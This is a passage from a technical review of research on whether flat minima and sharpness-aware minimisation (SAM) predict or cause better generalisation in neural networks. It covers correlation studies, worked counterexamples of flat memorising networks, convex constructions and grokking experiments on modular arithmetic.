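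| Bound based on worst-case sharpness | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.72 | −0.36 |
| Bound based on average sharpness | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.71 | −0.08 |
| Number of weights | −0.18 | −0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Bound based on how much each layer can amplify its input | −0.54 | −0.43 | −0.67 | −0.76 |
| True gap plus noise | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

Sharpness measures predicted the gap between training and test error best overall. The top measure, which is close to the one Keskar and colleagues had used, had a better average score than even the noisy version of the true gap. But it predicted the effect of the learning rate much better than that of dropout. Dropout reversed the relationship for the bound based on worst-case sharpness, since more dropout narrowed the gap but tended to raise the bound.

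Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the settings could explain the correlation. Whichever two settings they controlled for, the best sharpness measure still removed at least 5 per cent of the uncertainty about which of two networks had the smaller gap. This was clearly more than a random measure removed, but most of the uncertainty remained.

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues objected in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) that averages hide the settings in which a measure fails. They compared configurations that differed in one setting, such as two layers against three. They trained ten networks of each configuration, counted how many of the 100 resulting pairs each measure ranked wrongly, and judged the measure by its worst comparison. All 24 measures, including those based on sharpness, ranked every pair wrongly in at least one comparison.

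Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, but many failed in most of the comparisons that changed depth. For one of the better flatness measures, almost all the depth failures were on CIFAR-10, where the smaller networks overfitted badly. Width was hard to assess because it barely affected generalisation, with only 328 of 4,000 comparisons showing a difference larger than the noise.

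Judging a measure by its worst case is strict, because failing in one setting out of a thousand counts as much as failing in all of them. This standard suits a theory of generalisation, which should hold throughout its stated range. It is less clearly suited to someone who wants a rough guide to which network to use. But a person who trains for flatness usually works in one setting at a time, and a good average across settings doesn't help if flatness is misleading in theirs.

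### Transformers and fine-tuned models

The early studies used small convolutional networks. In 2023, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues tested two hypotheses on larger models in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*. The strong hypothesis is that sharpness correlates highly with test error. The weak one is that the flattest networks generalise well, even if some sharp ones do too. The weak hypothesis would be enough to justify flatness as a target.

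They mostly used adaptive sharpness, which scales each weight's perturbation to that weight's size, and computed it on groups of 256 examples. This measure still depends on how confident a network is, so they calculated it with the raw logits and again after dividing each example's logits by their standard deviation. Logits of 10 and 0 then become 2 and 0, as do logits of 20 and 0, so multiplying all of a network's logits by the same positive number can't make it look flatter. They compared networks only with others of the same architecture, measured on the same training examples.

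The first collection contained 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet with different amounts of augmentation, weight decay and dropout. Their test errors ranged from 21.8 to 37.2 per cent. With normalised logits, sharpness separated the networks trained with dropout from those trained without it, but these two groups did not correspond to low and high test error. With raw logits, sharpness correlated negatively with test error, so the flattest networks tended to have the highest error.

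The second collection consisted of CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, and 71 versions of it fine-tuned on ImageNet. Sharpness did not predict which versions had the lowest ImageNet error. On drawings, sketches and unusually difficult photographs of ImageNet's classes, flatter versions consistently did worse. The learning rate probably explains this. A higher learning rate led to flatter solutions but also changed more of the features CLIP had learned from its much larger original dataset, and those features worked better on unfamiliar images.

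The third collection held 50 copies of BERT, an early Google language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Only the random seed differed between copies. They did about equally well on ordinary test sentences, but on one set designed to defeat shallow strategies, their error rates ranged from 45 to 95 per cent. Sharpness did not explain the differences, as its correlation with error never exceeded 0.04.

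Many of the ImageNet networks had not fitted their training data completely, so the measurements may have captured slope more than curvature. To check this, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 ResNets and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept only those with a training error of at most 1 per cent. They varied the learning rate, augmentation, SAM's radius and mixup, which trains networks on blends of two images.

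Among ResNets trained with the same augmentation and mixup, flatter networks had lower test error. Across all the ResNets, the correlation between sharpness and test error was 0.30 for one version of adaptive sharpness and −0.36 for the other. The four-network example shows the same pattern. The transformers showed no strong positive correlation even within groups, and networks whose sharpness differed tenfold could have the same test error. The flattest networks did not reliably have the lowest test error either, so the results supported neither hypothesis.

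Higher learning rates gave flatter networks in both architectures. Flatness will therefore look like a good predictor of generalisation when a higher learning rate also improves generalisation, as it often does for ResNets trained from scratch, and will look harmful when a higher rate makes generalisation worse, as it did for CLIP on unfamiliar images.

The best measure of sharpness also depends on the data. Andriushchenko and colleagues showed this with diagonal linear networks, in which each coefficient is a product of two weights. With a suitable scaling of the perturbations, average sharpness equals the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and worst-case sharpness equals the largest absolute value. Coefficients of (2, 0, 0) give 2 on both measures, while (1, 1, 1) gives 3 and 1, so the first model is flatter by average sharpness and the second is flatter by worst-case sharpness.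 Average sharpness is the better guide if only a few inputs matter, and worst-case sharpness is better if they all matter about equally, so choosing which one to minimise requires knowing which case holds.

### Changing sharpness deliberately

Correlations across a mixed collection of models are hard to interpret because many things vary at once. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022) instead changed one aspect of training at a time, or two together, and recorded λmax and test accuracy in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*. Most of their experiments used a small convolutional network without batch normalisation on CIFAR-10. They trained every network to 99 per cent training accuracy, with batches of 100 or 5,000 images. In the dropout experiments, they used a simpler network that classified pictures of clothing.

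| Change | λmax | Test accuracy | Did lower λmax go with lower test error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher learning rate, batch of 100 | Fell | Rose | Yes |
| Higher learning rate, batch of 5,000 | Fell | Levelled off | No |
| Higher learning rate and batch size in proportion | Fell | About the same | No |
| SAM with larger ρ, batch of 100 | Fell | Rose | Yes |
| SAM with larger ρ, batch of 5,000 | Fell | No gain, or a small loss | No |
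| Dropout up to 20 per cent | Fell | Rose slightly | Yes |
| Much heavier dropout | Fell | Fell | No |
| Batch normalisation, high learning rate | Little change | Rose | No |
| Batch normalisation, low learning rate | Little change, or slightly lower | Fell | No |

The learning-rate results arise because large-batch training tends to settle where λmax is about 2/η, the stability limit for ordinary gradient descent with learning rate η, so λmax mostly reflects the learning rate and carries little extra information about the solution. Small-batch networks could also have considerably higher test accuracy than large-batch networks with similar λmax.

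The SAM result is the most relevant to flatness as a training target. With batches of 5,000, increasing ρ lowered λmax, as it did with batches of 100, but did not improve test accuracy. This looks like a Goodhart failure for λmax because the networks had the same training accuracy, although their training losses could have differed somewhat. The result also held for a ResNet without batch normalisation, trained with batches of 1,000. With batch normalisation, SAM improved accuracy even at a batch size of 5,000, but Kaur and colleagues ran that experiment only once per setting.

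The failure is consistent with Andriushchenko and Flammarion's finding that SAM helps less when many examples share one perturbation. Large-batch SAM may also have reduced the wrong kind of sharpness, since Wen and colleagues' analysis finds that full-batch SAM lowers λmax rather than the trace. Kaur and colleagues accept that their findings may not apply to the trace, but the experiment does show that lowering λmax is not enough to produce SAM's usual gain.

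Unlike Dinh and colleagues' rescaled networks, all of these came from standard training methods, and λmax still misled.

### Better measures of flatness

One response is that λmax and the trace are poor summaries of the Hessian. Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, propose its soft rank instead:

soft rank = sum over all eigenvalues h of h/(h + c)

where c is the strength of weight decay. A direction with curvature far above c adds nearly 1 to the sum, and one with curvature far below c adds almost nothing. The soft rank therefore roughly counts the directions in which the training data, rather than weight decay, determine the weights. In the following examples, c is 0.01.

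| Eigenvalues | λmax | Trace | Soft rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 1, 0.001 | 100 | 101 | 2.08 |
| 10, 1, 0.001 | 10 | 11 | 2.08 |
| 100, 0.001, 0.001 | 100 | 100 | 1.18 |

Cutting the largest eigenvalue by a factor of ten leaves the soft rank almost unchanged. Flattening the second direction nearly halves the soft rank, while λmax stays the same and the trace barely changes.

The soft rank follows from a classical result about the generalisation gap of a fitted model. Suppose a classifier is calibrated, so that predictions made with 70 per cent confidence are right 70 per cent of the time. Suppose also that its errors and confidence are unrelated to how its outputs respond to changes in the weights. If weight decay is weak and there are many training examples, the expected gap in loss is approximately the soft rank divided by the number of examples. With a soft rank of 500 and 10,000 examples,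 the gap would be about 0.05.

Shoham and colleagues tested the soft rank on three small networks and three image datasets, varying the amount of training data, weight decay, batch size and learning rate. They used the Fisher information matrix, a common approximation to the Hessian. The soft rank had a Kendall correlation of 0.84 with the generalisation gap, compared with 0.28 for the trace and 0.08 for the largest eigenvalue.

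The theory also addresses the rescaling argument. Rescaling leaves the loss on the data unchanged but changes the weight-decay penalty, so a rescaled network is generally no longer a minimum of the full objective. As weight decay tends to zero, the soft rank approaches the ordinary rank of the Hessian, which rescaling doesn't change.

The correlation was weaker for networks that overfitted, because they can be very confident about their mistakes and one cannot tell from the training data how often this happens. The experiments also varied weight decay, which appears in the formula, and the amount of training data, which strongly affects the gap, so some of the correlation may come from these settings. The experiments did not include a comparable test on large transformers like those on which adaptive sharpness failed.

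If the soft rank is the right measure, it partly supports the case for flatness but not the usual explanation of SAM. Reducing a few very large eigenvalues would hardly change the soft rank, so SAM would have to flatten many moderately curved directions to lower it.

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* that sharpness explains generalisation much better when combined with a measure of complexity, such as the length of the weight vector. They took pairs of networks in which one was both flatter and less complex, and counted how often that network had the larger generalisation gap. Random guessing would give 50 per cent.

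The size of the perturbation made a large difference. For ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 without batch normalisation, with the length of the weights as the measure of complexity, the trace of the scaled Hessian was wrong on 49.5 per cent of pairs. The average rise in loss when every weight changes at random by about half its size was wrong on 3.4 per cent. Switching between average and worst-case measures usually mattered less. Flatness over a wide region may therefore be informative even when curvature at a point is not.

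That region is far wider than SAM's. Changing every weight by about half its size gives a perturbation about half as long as the weight vector, which for Chen and colleagues' ImageNet transformer would be about 135, far above SAM's usual radii. The two lengths are not directly comparable, because SAM moves in a steep direction and these perturbations are random. Even so, evidence for wide flat regions does not automatically support flatness in SAM's much smaller neighbourhood.

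The most reliable complexity measure was the overall size of the network's logits, after subtracting the average logit for each example. When Cheng and colleagues pooled eight collections with different architectures and optimisers, combining it with the wide-region average gave an error rate of 6.6 per cent, against 27.0 per cent with the length of the weights. This success may come partly from defining the gap as the difference in loss, because large logits raise the loss from mistakes on test data even if the number of mistakes stays the same. For WideResNets without batch normalisation, all sixteen combinations got at least 27 per cent of pairs wrong.

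In *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026) apply a short series of SAM steps to a trained network, each on a fresh batch, and measure how much the sharpness fluctuates relative to the loss. This can expose a narrow flat spot beside a steep region, or a network that is flat on average but sharp on some examples. They report that their measure correlates more strongly with the generalisation gap than existing measures do, and that it better detects overfitted networks and hidden backdoors. It may be unreliable for judging SAM itself, however, because SAM already favours solutions that are stable under its own steps.

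### What the correlations imply for SAM

SAM can help even when sharpness and test error are only weakly correlated across networks. In the four-network example, it helped in both comparisons although the overall correlation was negative. Finding out whether SAM works in a given setting requires training with and without it while keeping everything else the same. Cheng and colleagues make the same point about weight decay. The length of the weight vector is an unreliable guide to generalisation, partly because rescaling changes it, yet penalising it often improves test performance.

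A strong correlation between sharpness and test error would not show that SAM works either. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of the support vector machine, a linear classifier that uses the shortest weight vector that classifies every training example correctly by at least a fixed margin. Short weights after training indicate well-separated classes, so their length can predict the error on new data. But halving the weights afterwards changes no predictions, so the error stays the same. Shrinking the weights to reduce the error would be a causal Goodhart failure, and targeting flatness could fail in the same way.

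An experiment that adds a measure to the training objective may show no gain even if the measure captures a useful property. Jiang and colleagues point out that the addition may make the network harder to train, or may duplicate something that ordinary training already does. These explanations do not fit Kaur and colleagues' large-batch networks very well, because SAM reduced λmax well below its level in ordinary training and the networks still reached 99 per cent training accuracy.

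## Simple models whose flattest solutions fail on new data

Dinh and colleagues' rescaled networks show that a sharp solution can generalise well. Someone who trains for flatness also needs to know whether a flat solution can generalise badly. Nobody can list and check all the flattest solutions of a large network, but in some small models one can calculate the lowest possible sharpness and write down networks that reach it. Some of these networks are useless on new data.

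### A lookup table as flat as the rule

In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) studied a simple task. An input is a list of d numbers, each 1 or −1, and the target is the product of the first two, x₁x₂. The network has one hidden layer, where each neuron applies a ReLU to a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant called a bias. The output is a weighted sum of the neurons' results. Wen and colleagues measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian because their 2022 analysis had found that SAM with a batch size of one lowers the trace.

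Such a network can memorise its training set with one neuron per example. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (Harwani, 2026) gives a version that is easy to check by hand. The neuron for a training input x with target y has input weights rx, a bias of −r(d − 1) and an output weight of y/r, where r is a positive scale. With d = 15 and r = 2, the input weights are 2x, the bias is −28 and the output weight is ½ or −½.

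On its own training input, this neuron computes 2 × 15 − 28 = 2 and contributes the correct answer, 1 or −1, to the output. An input that differs in one position gives 2 × 13 − 28 = −2, which the ReLU turns into 0. Inputs that differ in more positions give lower values, which also become 0. The network therefore fits every training example exactly and outputs 0 for every other input.

Four neurons are enough to compute the rule itself, one for each combination of signs of x₁ and x₂. The neuron for (1, −1), for example, has weights of 2 and −2 on the first two inputs and 0 on the rest, a bias of −2 and an output weight of −½. Its value before activation is 2 when x₁ and x₂ have those signs and −2 or −6 otherwise. Exactly one neuron fires on any input, and the output is always x₁x₂.

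To compare the two networks, take half the mean squared error as the loss. For a network that fits every example, the trace of the Hessian is then the average squared length of the output's gradient. One neuron fires on each training input in both networks. The output changes at rate r with that neuron's output weight, and at rate 1/r or −1/r with each of its d input weights and its bias. This gives

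trace = r² + (d + 1)/r²

which is 4 + 16/4 = 8 in both cases.

Both networks are as flat as possible by this measure, because no network of this kind that fits the data can have a lower trace. For a given example, let A be the length of the vector of values that the active neurons pass on, and B the length of the vector of their output weights. The squared length of the gradient is A² + (d + 1)B². The output is 1 or −1, so AB is at least 1 and the squared length is at least 2√(d + 1) = 8.

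| | Memorising network | Four-neuron network |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | 8 | 8 |
| λmax with 100 training examples | 0.08 | At least 1.19 |
| Output on training inputs | Correct | Correct |
| Output on all other inputs | 0 | Correct |

The memorising network is even flatter than the four-neuron network when measured by λmax. Its examples use separate neurons, so their gradients are orthogonal and every non-zero eigenvalue is 8 divided by the number of examples. In the four-neuron network, at least a quarter of the examples share a neuron, so their curvature adds up in the same direction and makes λmax larger.

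There are 32,768 possible inputs when d = 15. After training on 1,000 of them, the memorising network outputs 0 on the remaining 97 per cent, so it does no better there than a network that always outputs 0.

Harwani also describes networks with one neuron for each combination of signs of the first C inputs. All of them compute the rule and have a trace of 8, whether C is 2 and each neuron covers a quarter of all possible inputs, or C is 15 and each neuron covers just one. The memorising network becomes the C = 15 network once it has seen all the data.

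### How bias and normalisation change the result

Wen and colleagues compared four versions of the two-layer network. Their proofs concern which solutions are flattest, and their results for SAM come only from experiments. They ran SAM with a batch size of one on networks with 500 hidden neurons, using 100 training examples and d = 30.

| Network | What they proved about the flattest solutions | What SAM found |
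|---|---|---|
| No bias | All generalise, given enough data | A solution that generalises |
| Bias and simplified batch normalisation | All generalise, for certain training sets | A solution that generalises |
| Bias | Some memorise and some compute the rule | A solution that generalises badly |
| Bias and simplified layer normalisation | Some memorise and some compute the rule | A solution that generalises |

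Removing the bias rules out the lookup table. If a neuron without a bias is inactive on an input x, it is active on −x, unless its weighted sum is exactly zero. It therefore responds to about half of all inputs and cannot single out one training example. Because each neuron adds curvature at many examples, a low trace keeps the weights small overall and limits how complicated the function can be. Wen and colleagues proved that the expected squared error of every flattest solution is at most about d/n, up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of training examples.

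With batch normalisation, memorising increases sharpness. The simplified version divides each neuron's activation by its root mean square over the training set. A neuron that fires on only one example in n therefore has a normalised activation proportional to √n, which makes the output very sensitive to that neuron's output weight. Enlarging the first-layer weights can make their share of the trace arbitrarily small. Without that share, the lowest trace is 2√n for the memorising network (20 with 100 examples) and 4 for the four-neuron network if the four sign combinations are equally common.

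SAM found something close to the four-neuron solution in this case. The first-layer weights on each of the two relevant inputs had a combined length of about 42.5, compared with at most 5.65 for any other input.

On a network with a bias and no normalisation, SAM reached a flatter minimum than full-batch gradient descent with weight decay, but it generalised much worse. Its performance on new data began to decline after 4,000 epochs. This looks like a Goodhart failure, although part of the difference could come from the SAM run's lack of weight decay, which penalises the memorising network's longer weight vector. Comparing architectures avoids this problem because SAM used no weight decay in either case. It generalised perfectly when the network had no bias and failed when it had one.

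The failure also appeared in a three-layer network and with a logistic loss that used slightly softened labels. It appeared with softplus too, a smooth version of ReLU for which nobody has proved that memorising solutions can be the flattest.

The most surprising result comes from layer normalisation, where the memorising network and the four-neuron network both reach the lowest possible trace of 1. The simplified version divides the vector of hidden activations by its length, so the vector always has length 1 and the output weights contribute exactly 1 to the trace. In both networks, only one neuron fires on each example. Its normalised activation stays at 1 when the first-layer weights change slightly, so those weights contribute nothing.

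SAM still found networks that generalised almost perfectly, even when Wen and colleagues limited the size of the first-layer weights, which stopped SAM from lowering sharpness simply by enlarging them. Since the trace does not favour either kind of solution, something else about training, which Wen and colleagues do not identify, must have led SAM to the one that generalises. One candidate is the path training takes, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion found to favour sparse solutions in diagonal linear networks.

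### Other inputs and other losses

Inputs whose entries are all 1 or −1 suit memorisation because each input is a corner of a cube, so a single neuron can separate it from all the others. Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026), in *Flatness and Generalization*, asked whether the flattest solutions do better with normally distributed inputs. They studied two-layer networks without biases on tasks where the target depends on only a few input directions, and used as many training examples as input dimensions.

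Vardhan and colleagues compared networks after rescaling each one to be as flat as possible, which removes Dinh and colleagues' objection. In ReLU networks, one class of bad solutions, whose neurons point away from the relevant directions, is still at least about √n times as sharp as the theoretical minimum, where n is the number of examples. With 10,000 examples, that is 100 times. They also proved that if the target is a sum of functions that each depend on a single direction, the flattest solutions approach the best possible loss on new data as n grows.

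The second result requires that a network of the same type can represent the target almost exactly, and that the noise in the labels shrinks slightly faster than 1/n. The simulations mostly agreed with the theory, but the flattest solution did not generalise when the target depended on a single direction through a ReLU.

Vardhan and colleagues extend their results to networks with biases, but only for activations that are non-zero on both sides of zero, which excludes ReLU. Wen and colleagues' theorem about memorising solutions requires only that each training input be a corner of the smallest convex region containing them all. A set of d normally distributed inputs in d dimensions almost certainly meets this condition. For ReLU networks with biases, a memorising solution can therefore be among the flattest for these inputs too.

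With more data, flatness does offer some protection in networks with biases, but this protection weakens quickly as the input dimension d grows. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) studies two-layer ReLU networks with squared loss and inputs spread evenly over a ball, and considers every solution whose λmax is low enough to be stable at a given learning rate. The largest generalisation gap among these solutions shrinks as the number of training examples n grows, but in the worst case no faster than n^(−2/(d+1)). At that rate, halving the gap takes four times as much data when d = 3 and 1,024 times as much when d = 19. For solutions with small weights, the gap shrinks about as n^(−1/4), so 16 times as much data is enough to halve it in any dimension.

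The cause is similar to the lookup table's. In high dimensions, a neuron's weights can easily point in a direction that isolates a few training inputs, and the weights can then be large while hardly affecting λmax.

Liang and colleagues also saw this in trained networks. They fitted a network to 512 noisy examples of a ten-dimensional linear function. With a learning rate of 0.9, the network overfitted, and its neurons ended up firing on no more than about 10 per cent of the data. With a learning rate of 0.01 and weight decay, the neurons stayed widely active and the network did not overfit, but the experiment does not separate the effects of the two settings.

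Flat solutions can fail on new data even with a single input dimension if the loss is logistic, as it usually is in classification. *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (Qiao and Wang, 2025) constructs networks that fit any set of labels, including random ones, by outputting γ or −γ on each training example. It proves that λmax for these networks is at most a constant times (n²γ + 1)e^(−γ). For 100 examples and γ = 30, that expression is about 0.00000003. The curvature is so small because the network is extremely confident on every training example.

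With squared loss, by contrast, a one-dimensional network that fits noisy labels exactly must be sharp. Qiao and Wang also proved that limiting the size of the weights restores a guarantee for logistic loss.

### Convex problems

Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2026), in *Flat Minima and Generalization*, found similar failures for convex losses, so such failures do not require the complicated loss surfaces of neural networks. A straight line between two points on a convex loss surface never passes below the surface, so there are no separate basins to get stuck in. The losses they studied are also smooth, meaning that the gradient changes at no more than a fixed rate β. When some solution also fits all n training examples, ordinary gradient descent is known to achieve an expected loss on new data of order 1/n.

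Their first example has N = 2ⁿ weights w₁ to w_N and one extra weight u. Each data point is a list of N random bits z₁ to z_N, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The loss is

½ max(√(z₁w₁² + … + z_N w_N² + u²) − R, 0)²

where R is at most ½. The loss is exactly zero for every data point when the weights are within R of the origin.

With three training examples, N is 8. Each bit has a one in eight chance of being 0 in all three examples, so the chance that at least one bit is 0 in all three is about 66 per cent. That bit's weight has no effect on the training loss. Setting this weight to 1 and the others to 0 gives a training loss of zero, and the loss stays at zero if the weights move by a distance of R or less. But half of all new data points have a 1 in that position, and each has a loss of ½(1 − R)². With R = 0.1, the average loss on new data is about 0.20. More training data does not help,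 because the number of bits grows with the number of examples.

The same problem has a sharp solution, with u = R and every other weight set to 0, that gives zero loss on all data. It lies at the edge of the flat region, so increasing u by δ raises the loss by ½δ². With a perturbation radius ρ of 0.1, its neighbourhood loss is 0.005, compared with 0 for the bad solution. Minimising the neighbourhood loss would therefore favour the bad solution. But the origin is both flat and good, and Schliserman and colleagues leave open whether there are problems in which every flat solution fails.

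They then asked where training ends up, starting with exact descent on the neighbourhood loss. This method takes its gradient at the true highest point within ρ instead of SAM's estimate. After T steps with a small enough learning rate η, the average of the weights along the way satisfies

neighbourhood loss ≤ D²/(ηT) + 4β max(ρ − R, 0)²

where D is the distance from the starting point to the centre of the flat region. The method therefore reaches a flat solution if ρ is no more than slightly larger than R, but that solution can still be bad.

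In the example that proves this, the bits are 1 or −1, and each controls T weights. A weight adds to the loss only when its sign matches its bit. One of the bits happens to be 1 in every training example. Training starts at the origin, which is already a perfect solution. But ρ is larger than R, so the worst perturbation raises one of that bit's weights enough to cause a loss. The update then lowers that weight by η(ρ − R). Negative values add no loss on the training examples, so no later update raises the weight again, and the next step lowers another of the bit's weights in the same way.

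With η = 0.25, R = 0.05, ρ = 0.06 and 10,000 steps, each weight moves by only 0.0025, but the weight vector ends up 0.25 from the origin. Gradient descent would have stayed at the origin. The neighbourhood loss is only 0.00005, but the average loss on new data has risen from 0 to 0.01 because half of all new data points have a −1 in that position. The harm grows in proportion to η²(ρ − R)²T.

Schliserman and colleagues proved that SAM's training loss satisfies the same bound as the neighbourhood loss above, but that SAM can still stop at a sharp minimum. This can happen with a single weight w and the loss ½ max(|w| − 0.1, 0)². Starting at w = 0.11 with ρ = 0.1 and η = 0.1, SAM computes a gradient of 0.11 at w = 0.21 and moves to w = 0.099. The gradient there is zero, so SAM stops just inside the flat region. Its neighbourhood loss is about 0.005, compared with zero at w = 0.

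A separate construction makes SAM generalise badly. SAM always perturbs the weights by the full radius ρ, however small the gradient, so a tiny slope in an unhelpful direction can produce an update of size ηρ. The construction links many such directions so that each update triggers the next, and the loss on new data grows in proportion to η²ρ²T. This example has no flat region, so it does not show SAM reaching a flat but bad solution instead of a good one.

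Schliserman and colleagues also proved upper bounds on the harm. For both exact descent and SAM, with n steps, a learning rate proportional to 1/β and ρ at most about 1/√n above R, the expected loss on new data is at most a constant times

β/n + βρ²n

The bound for gradient descent has only the first term. With β = 1, n = 10,000 and ρ = 0.05, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is 25, so the SAM bound is too loose to be useful at a typical radius. The second term is as small as the first only when ρ is about 1/n or less.

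### How much the constructions matter in practice

These examples refute the general claim that flat solutions generalise well. The failures occur for the trace, λmax and the neighbourhood loss, so they do not depend on an obscure measure of sharpness. They do not depend on reparametrisation either, because the memorising and four-neuron networks agree on the training data but differ everywhere else.

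The examples give little indication of how often trained networks behave this way. In the convex constructions, the number of weights grows exponentially with the amount of data, so 50 training examples would require about 10¹⁵ weights. In the proof for exact descent, Schliserman and colleagues also choose which of several equally bad perturbations the algorithm uses. Their lower bounds for both algorithms assume that ρ is larger than the flat region, and they do not know what happens when ρ is smaller. The plain-language summary of *Flat Minima and Generalization* warns against concluding that flatness is useless.

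The experiments with biased networks are closer to practice because SAM found the bad solutions itself. But the networks had only two or three layers, and the main task had only 100 training examples out of about a billion possible inputs. Wen and colleagues also trained for up to 400,000 epochs, until sharpness was close to its minimum in the cases where they could calculate that minimum. One would expect an extremal Goodhart failure under this kind of pressure. In benchmark studies, researchers train with SAM for far fewer epochs and choose ρ on held-out data, so they would probably reject a network that had started to memorise.

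Normalisation, which most modern image networks and transformers use in some form, may also protect many practical networks. SAM generalised in both of the normalised networks that Wen and colleagues studied, although they used simplified forms of normalisation. In Kaur and colleagues' experiments, large-batch SAM helped only when the networks used batch normalisation, but that result comes from single runs.

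A more direct check would be to count how many training examples each neuron responds to, as Liang and colleagues did. If SAM lowered sharpness in a ReLU network while its neurons fired on fewer and fewer examples, the network could be moving towards a lookup table.

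## Flat networks that memorise modular arithmetic

Small transformers trained on modular arithmetic offer a more realistic test of flat solutions that memorise, because in ordinary training they often memorise the training data long before they learn the rule. In experiments by Harwani, SAM alone made these networks very flat, but none of them learned the rule. With weight decay, nearly all of them learned it, and adding SAM usually made them learn it sooner.

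### Grokking and the delay before generalisation

Modular addition wraps around like a clock face, so 90 + 20 modulo 97 is 13. A network trains on some of the possible sums and must predict the rest. Each number is a separate symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 20 comes after 19.

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on half of all division problems modulo 97. It fitted nearly all of its training problems within 1,000 steps, but it solved very few of the others until about 100,000 steps and needed nearly a million to solve almost all of them. Power and colleagues called this late and often sudden improvement grokking.

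A network usually improves on training and held-out data at the same time, so it is hard to tell whether a property goes with generalisation or only with a good fit to the training data. In grokking, the network reaches near-perfect training accuracy before it generalises and keeps it afterwards. Any property already present during memorisation therefore cannot be sufficient for generalisation. Researchers can also intervene during the delay between memorisation and generalisation.

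Power and colleagues found early evidence linking flatness to generalisation in networks trained to combine permutations of five objects. The networks differed only in their random starting weights, and the researchers stopped training when about half had generalised. Sharpness had a rank correlation of −0.80 with validation accuracy. They suggested that grokking may happen only after the weights reach a flatter region, but this correlation does not show whether flatness causes generalisation.

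### Training networks away from flatness

Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, tracked relative flatness during grokking, using the proxy that Opazo later criticised because it can change when the classifier's function does not. The proxy stayed high during memorisation and fell sharply as validation accuracy began to rise. Neural collapse, in which the features of each class cluster around a single point, began earlier. Preventing it in a CIFAR-10 network did not reduce accuracy.

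To test whether flatness matters, the researchers rewarded sharpness by subtracting a multiple of the proxy from the training loss. All the networks still reached almost 100 per cent training accuracy, but their validation accuracy was lower.

| Network and data | Ordinary training (%) | Sharpness rewarded (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 78 | 60 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 42 | 38 |
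| TinyBERT, SST-5 (sentiment of film reviews) | 44 | 38 |
| DistilGPT2, SST-5 | 45 | 37 |

When Han and colleagues removed the regulariser partway through training, validation accuracy rose to about the ordinary level and the proxy fell, from 2,210 to 1.9 on CIFAR-10. They concluded that relative flatness is "potentially necessary" for generalisation.

The recovery is weaker evidence than it looks because they changed the optimiser at the same moment. On CIFAR-10 they raised the learning rate tenfold and added weight decay, either of which could have helped. Opazo reran their released code with the three published seeds and saw accuracy fall and recover each time. But only one run showed what a delay like grokking requires, a network that memorises the training set while falling at least ten points short on test data.

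The regulariser also made the networks much less confident. Han and colleagues scaled the features to length 1 and capped the length of the last layer's weights at 50, so with ten classes the proxy could not exceed 50² × 0.9 = 2,250. A value of 2,210 requires nearly equal probabilities for all ten classes. These probabilities were computed from halved logits, which makes them more even, but the network's actual probability for the correct class still averaged at most about 0.42. The training loss was therefore at least about 0.87, whereas a confident network that fits its data has a loss near zero. The test for a Goodhart failure requires comparable training losses, which the two networks did not have, so the lower accuracy may come from an overly strong regulariser rather than from sharpness.

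Results with a weaker regulariser count against the claim that flatness is necessary. At a tenth of the strength on CIFAR-10, the proxy stayed high, but validation accuracy ended only slightly below the usual 78 per cent.

### SAM with and without weight decay

Harwani did the opposite, training for flatness to see whether generalisation followed. The task was addition modulo 97 or 113, with 30 per cent of the number pairs for training and 70 per cent for validation. The networks were transformers with one or two layers and about 227,000 or 427,000 weights. Harwani trained them with weight decay, with SAM, with both and with neither, using five random seeds and, for SAM, nine values of ρ from 0.01 to 1.25. A run counted as generalising once training and validation accuracy both exceeded 99 per cent.

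None of the 180 runs with SAM alone or the 20 runs without regularisation generalised. Of the 200 runs with weight decay, with or without SAM, 198 generalised. The table gives averages at the end of training for two of the four combinations of network and modulus. A lower proxy means a flatter network.

| Network and modulus | Training | Validation accuracy (%) | λmax | Relative-flatness proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
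| One layer, 113 | No regularisation | 30.7 | 0.0021 | 48 |
| One layer, 113 | SAM, ρ = 0.01 | 30.7 | 0.00067 | 8.8 |
| One layer, 113 | SAM, ρ = 0.5 | 42.4 | 0.00003 | 0.28 |
| One layer, 113 | Weight decay | 100 | 0.055 | 9.2 |
| One layer, 113 | Weight decay and SAM, ρ = 0.5 | 100 | 1.3 | 1,562 |
| Two layers, 97 | No regularisation | 34.5 | 4.1 | 1,669 |
| Two layers, 97 | SAM, ρ = 0.5 | 29.8 | 0.0010 | 0.89 |
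| Two layers, 97 | Weight decay | 82.1 | 23,300 | 3,840,000 |
| Two layers, 97 | Weight decay and SAM, ρ = 0.5 | 100 | 5.3 | 2,192 |

The networks that failed to generalise had an average validation accuracy of between 26 and 45 per cent in each setting, while guessing would give about 1 per cent, so they were not pure lookup tables. SAM alone improved accuracy somewhat in the one-layer networks, but not enough to suggest that they had learned the rule.

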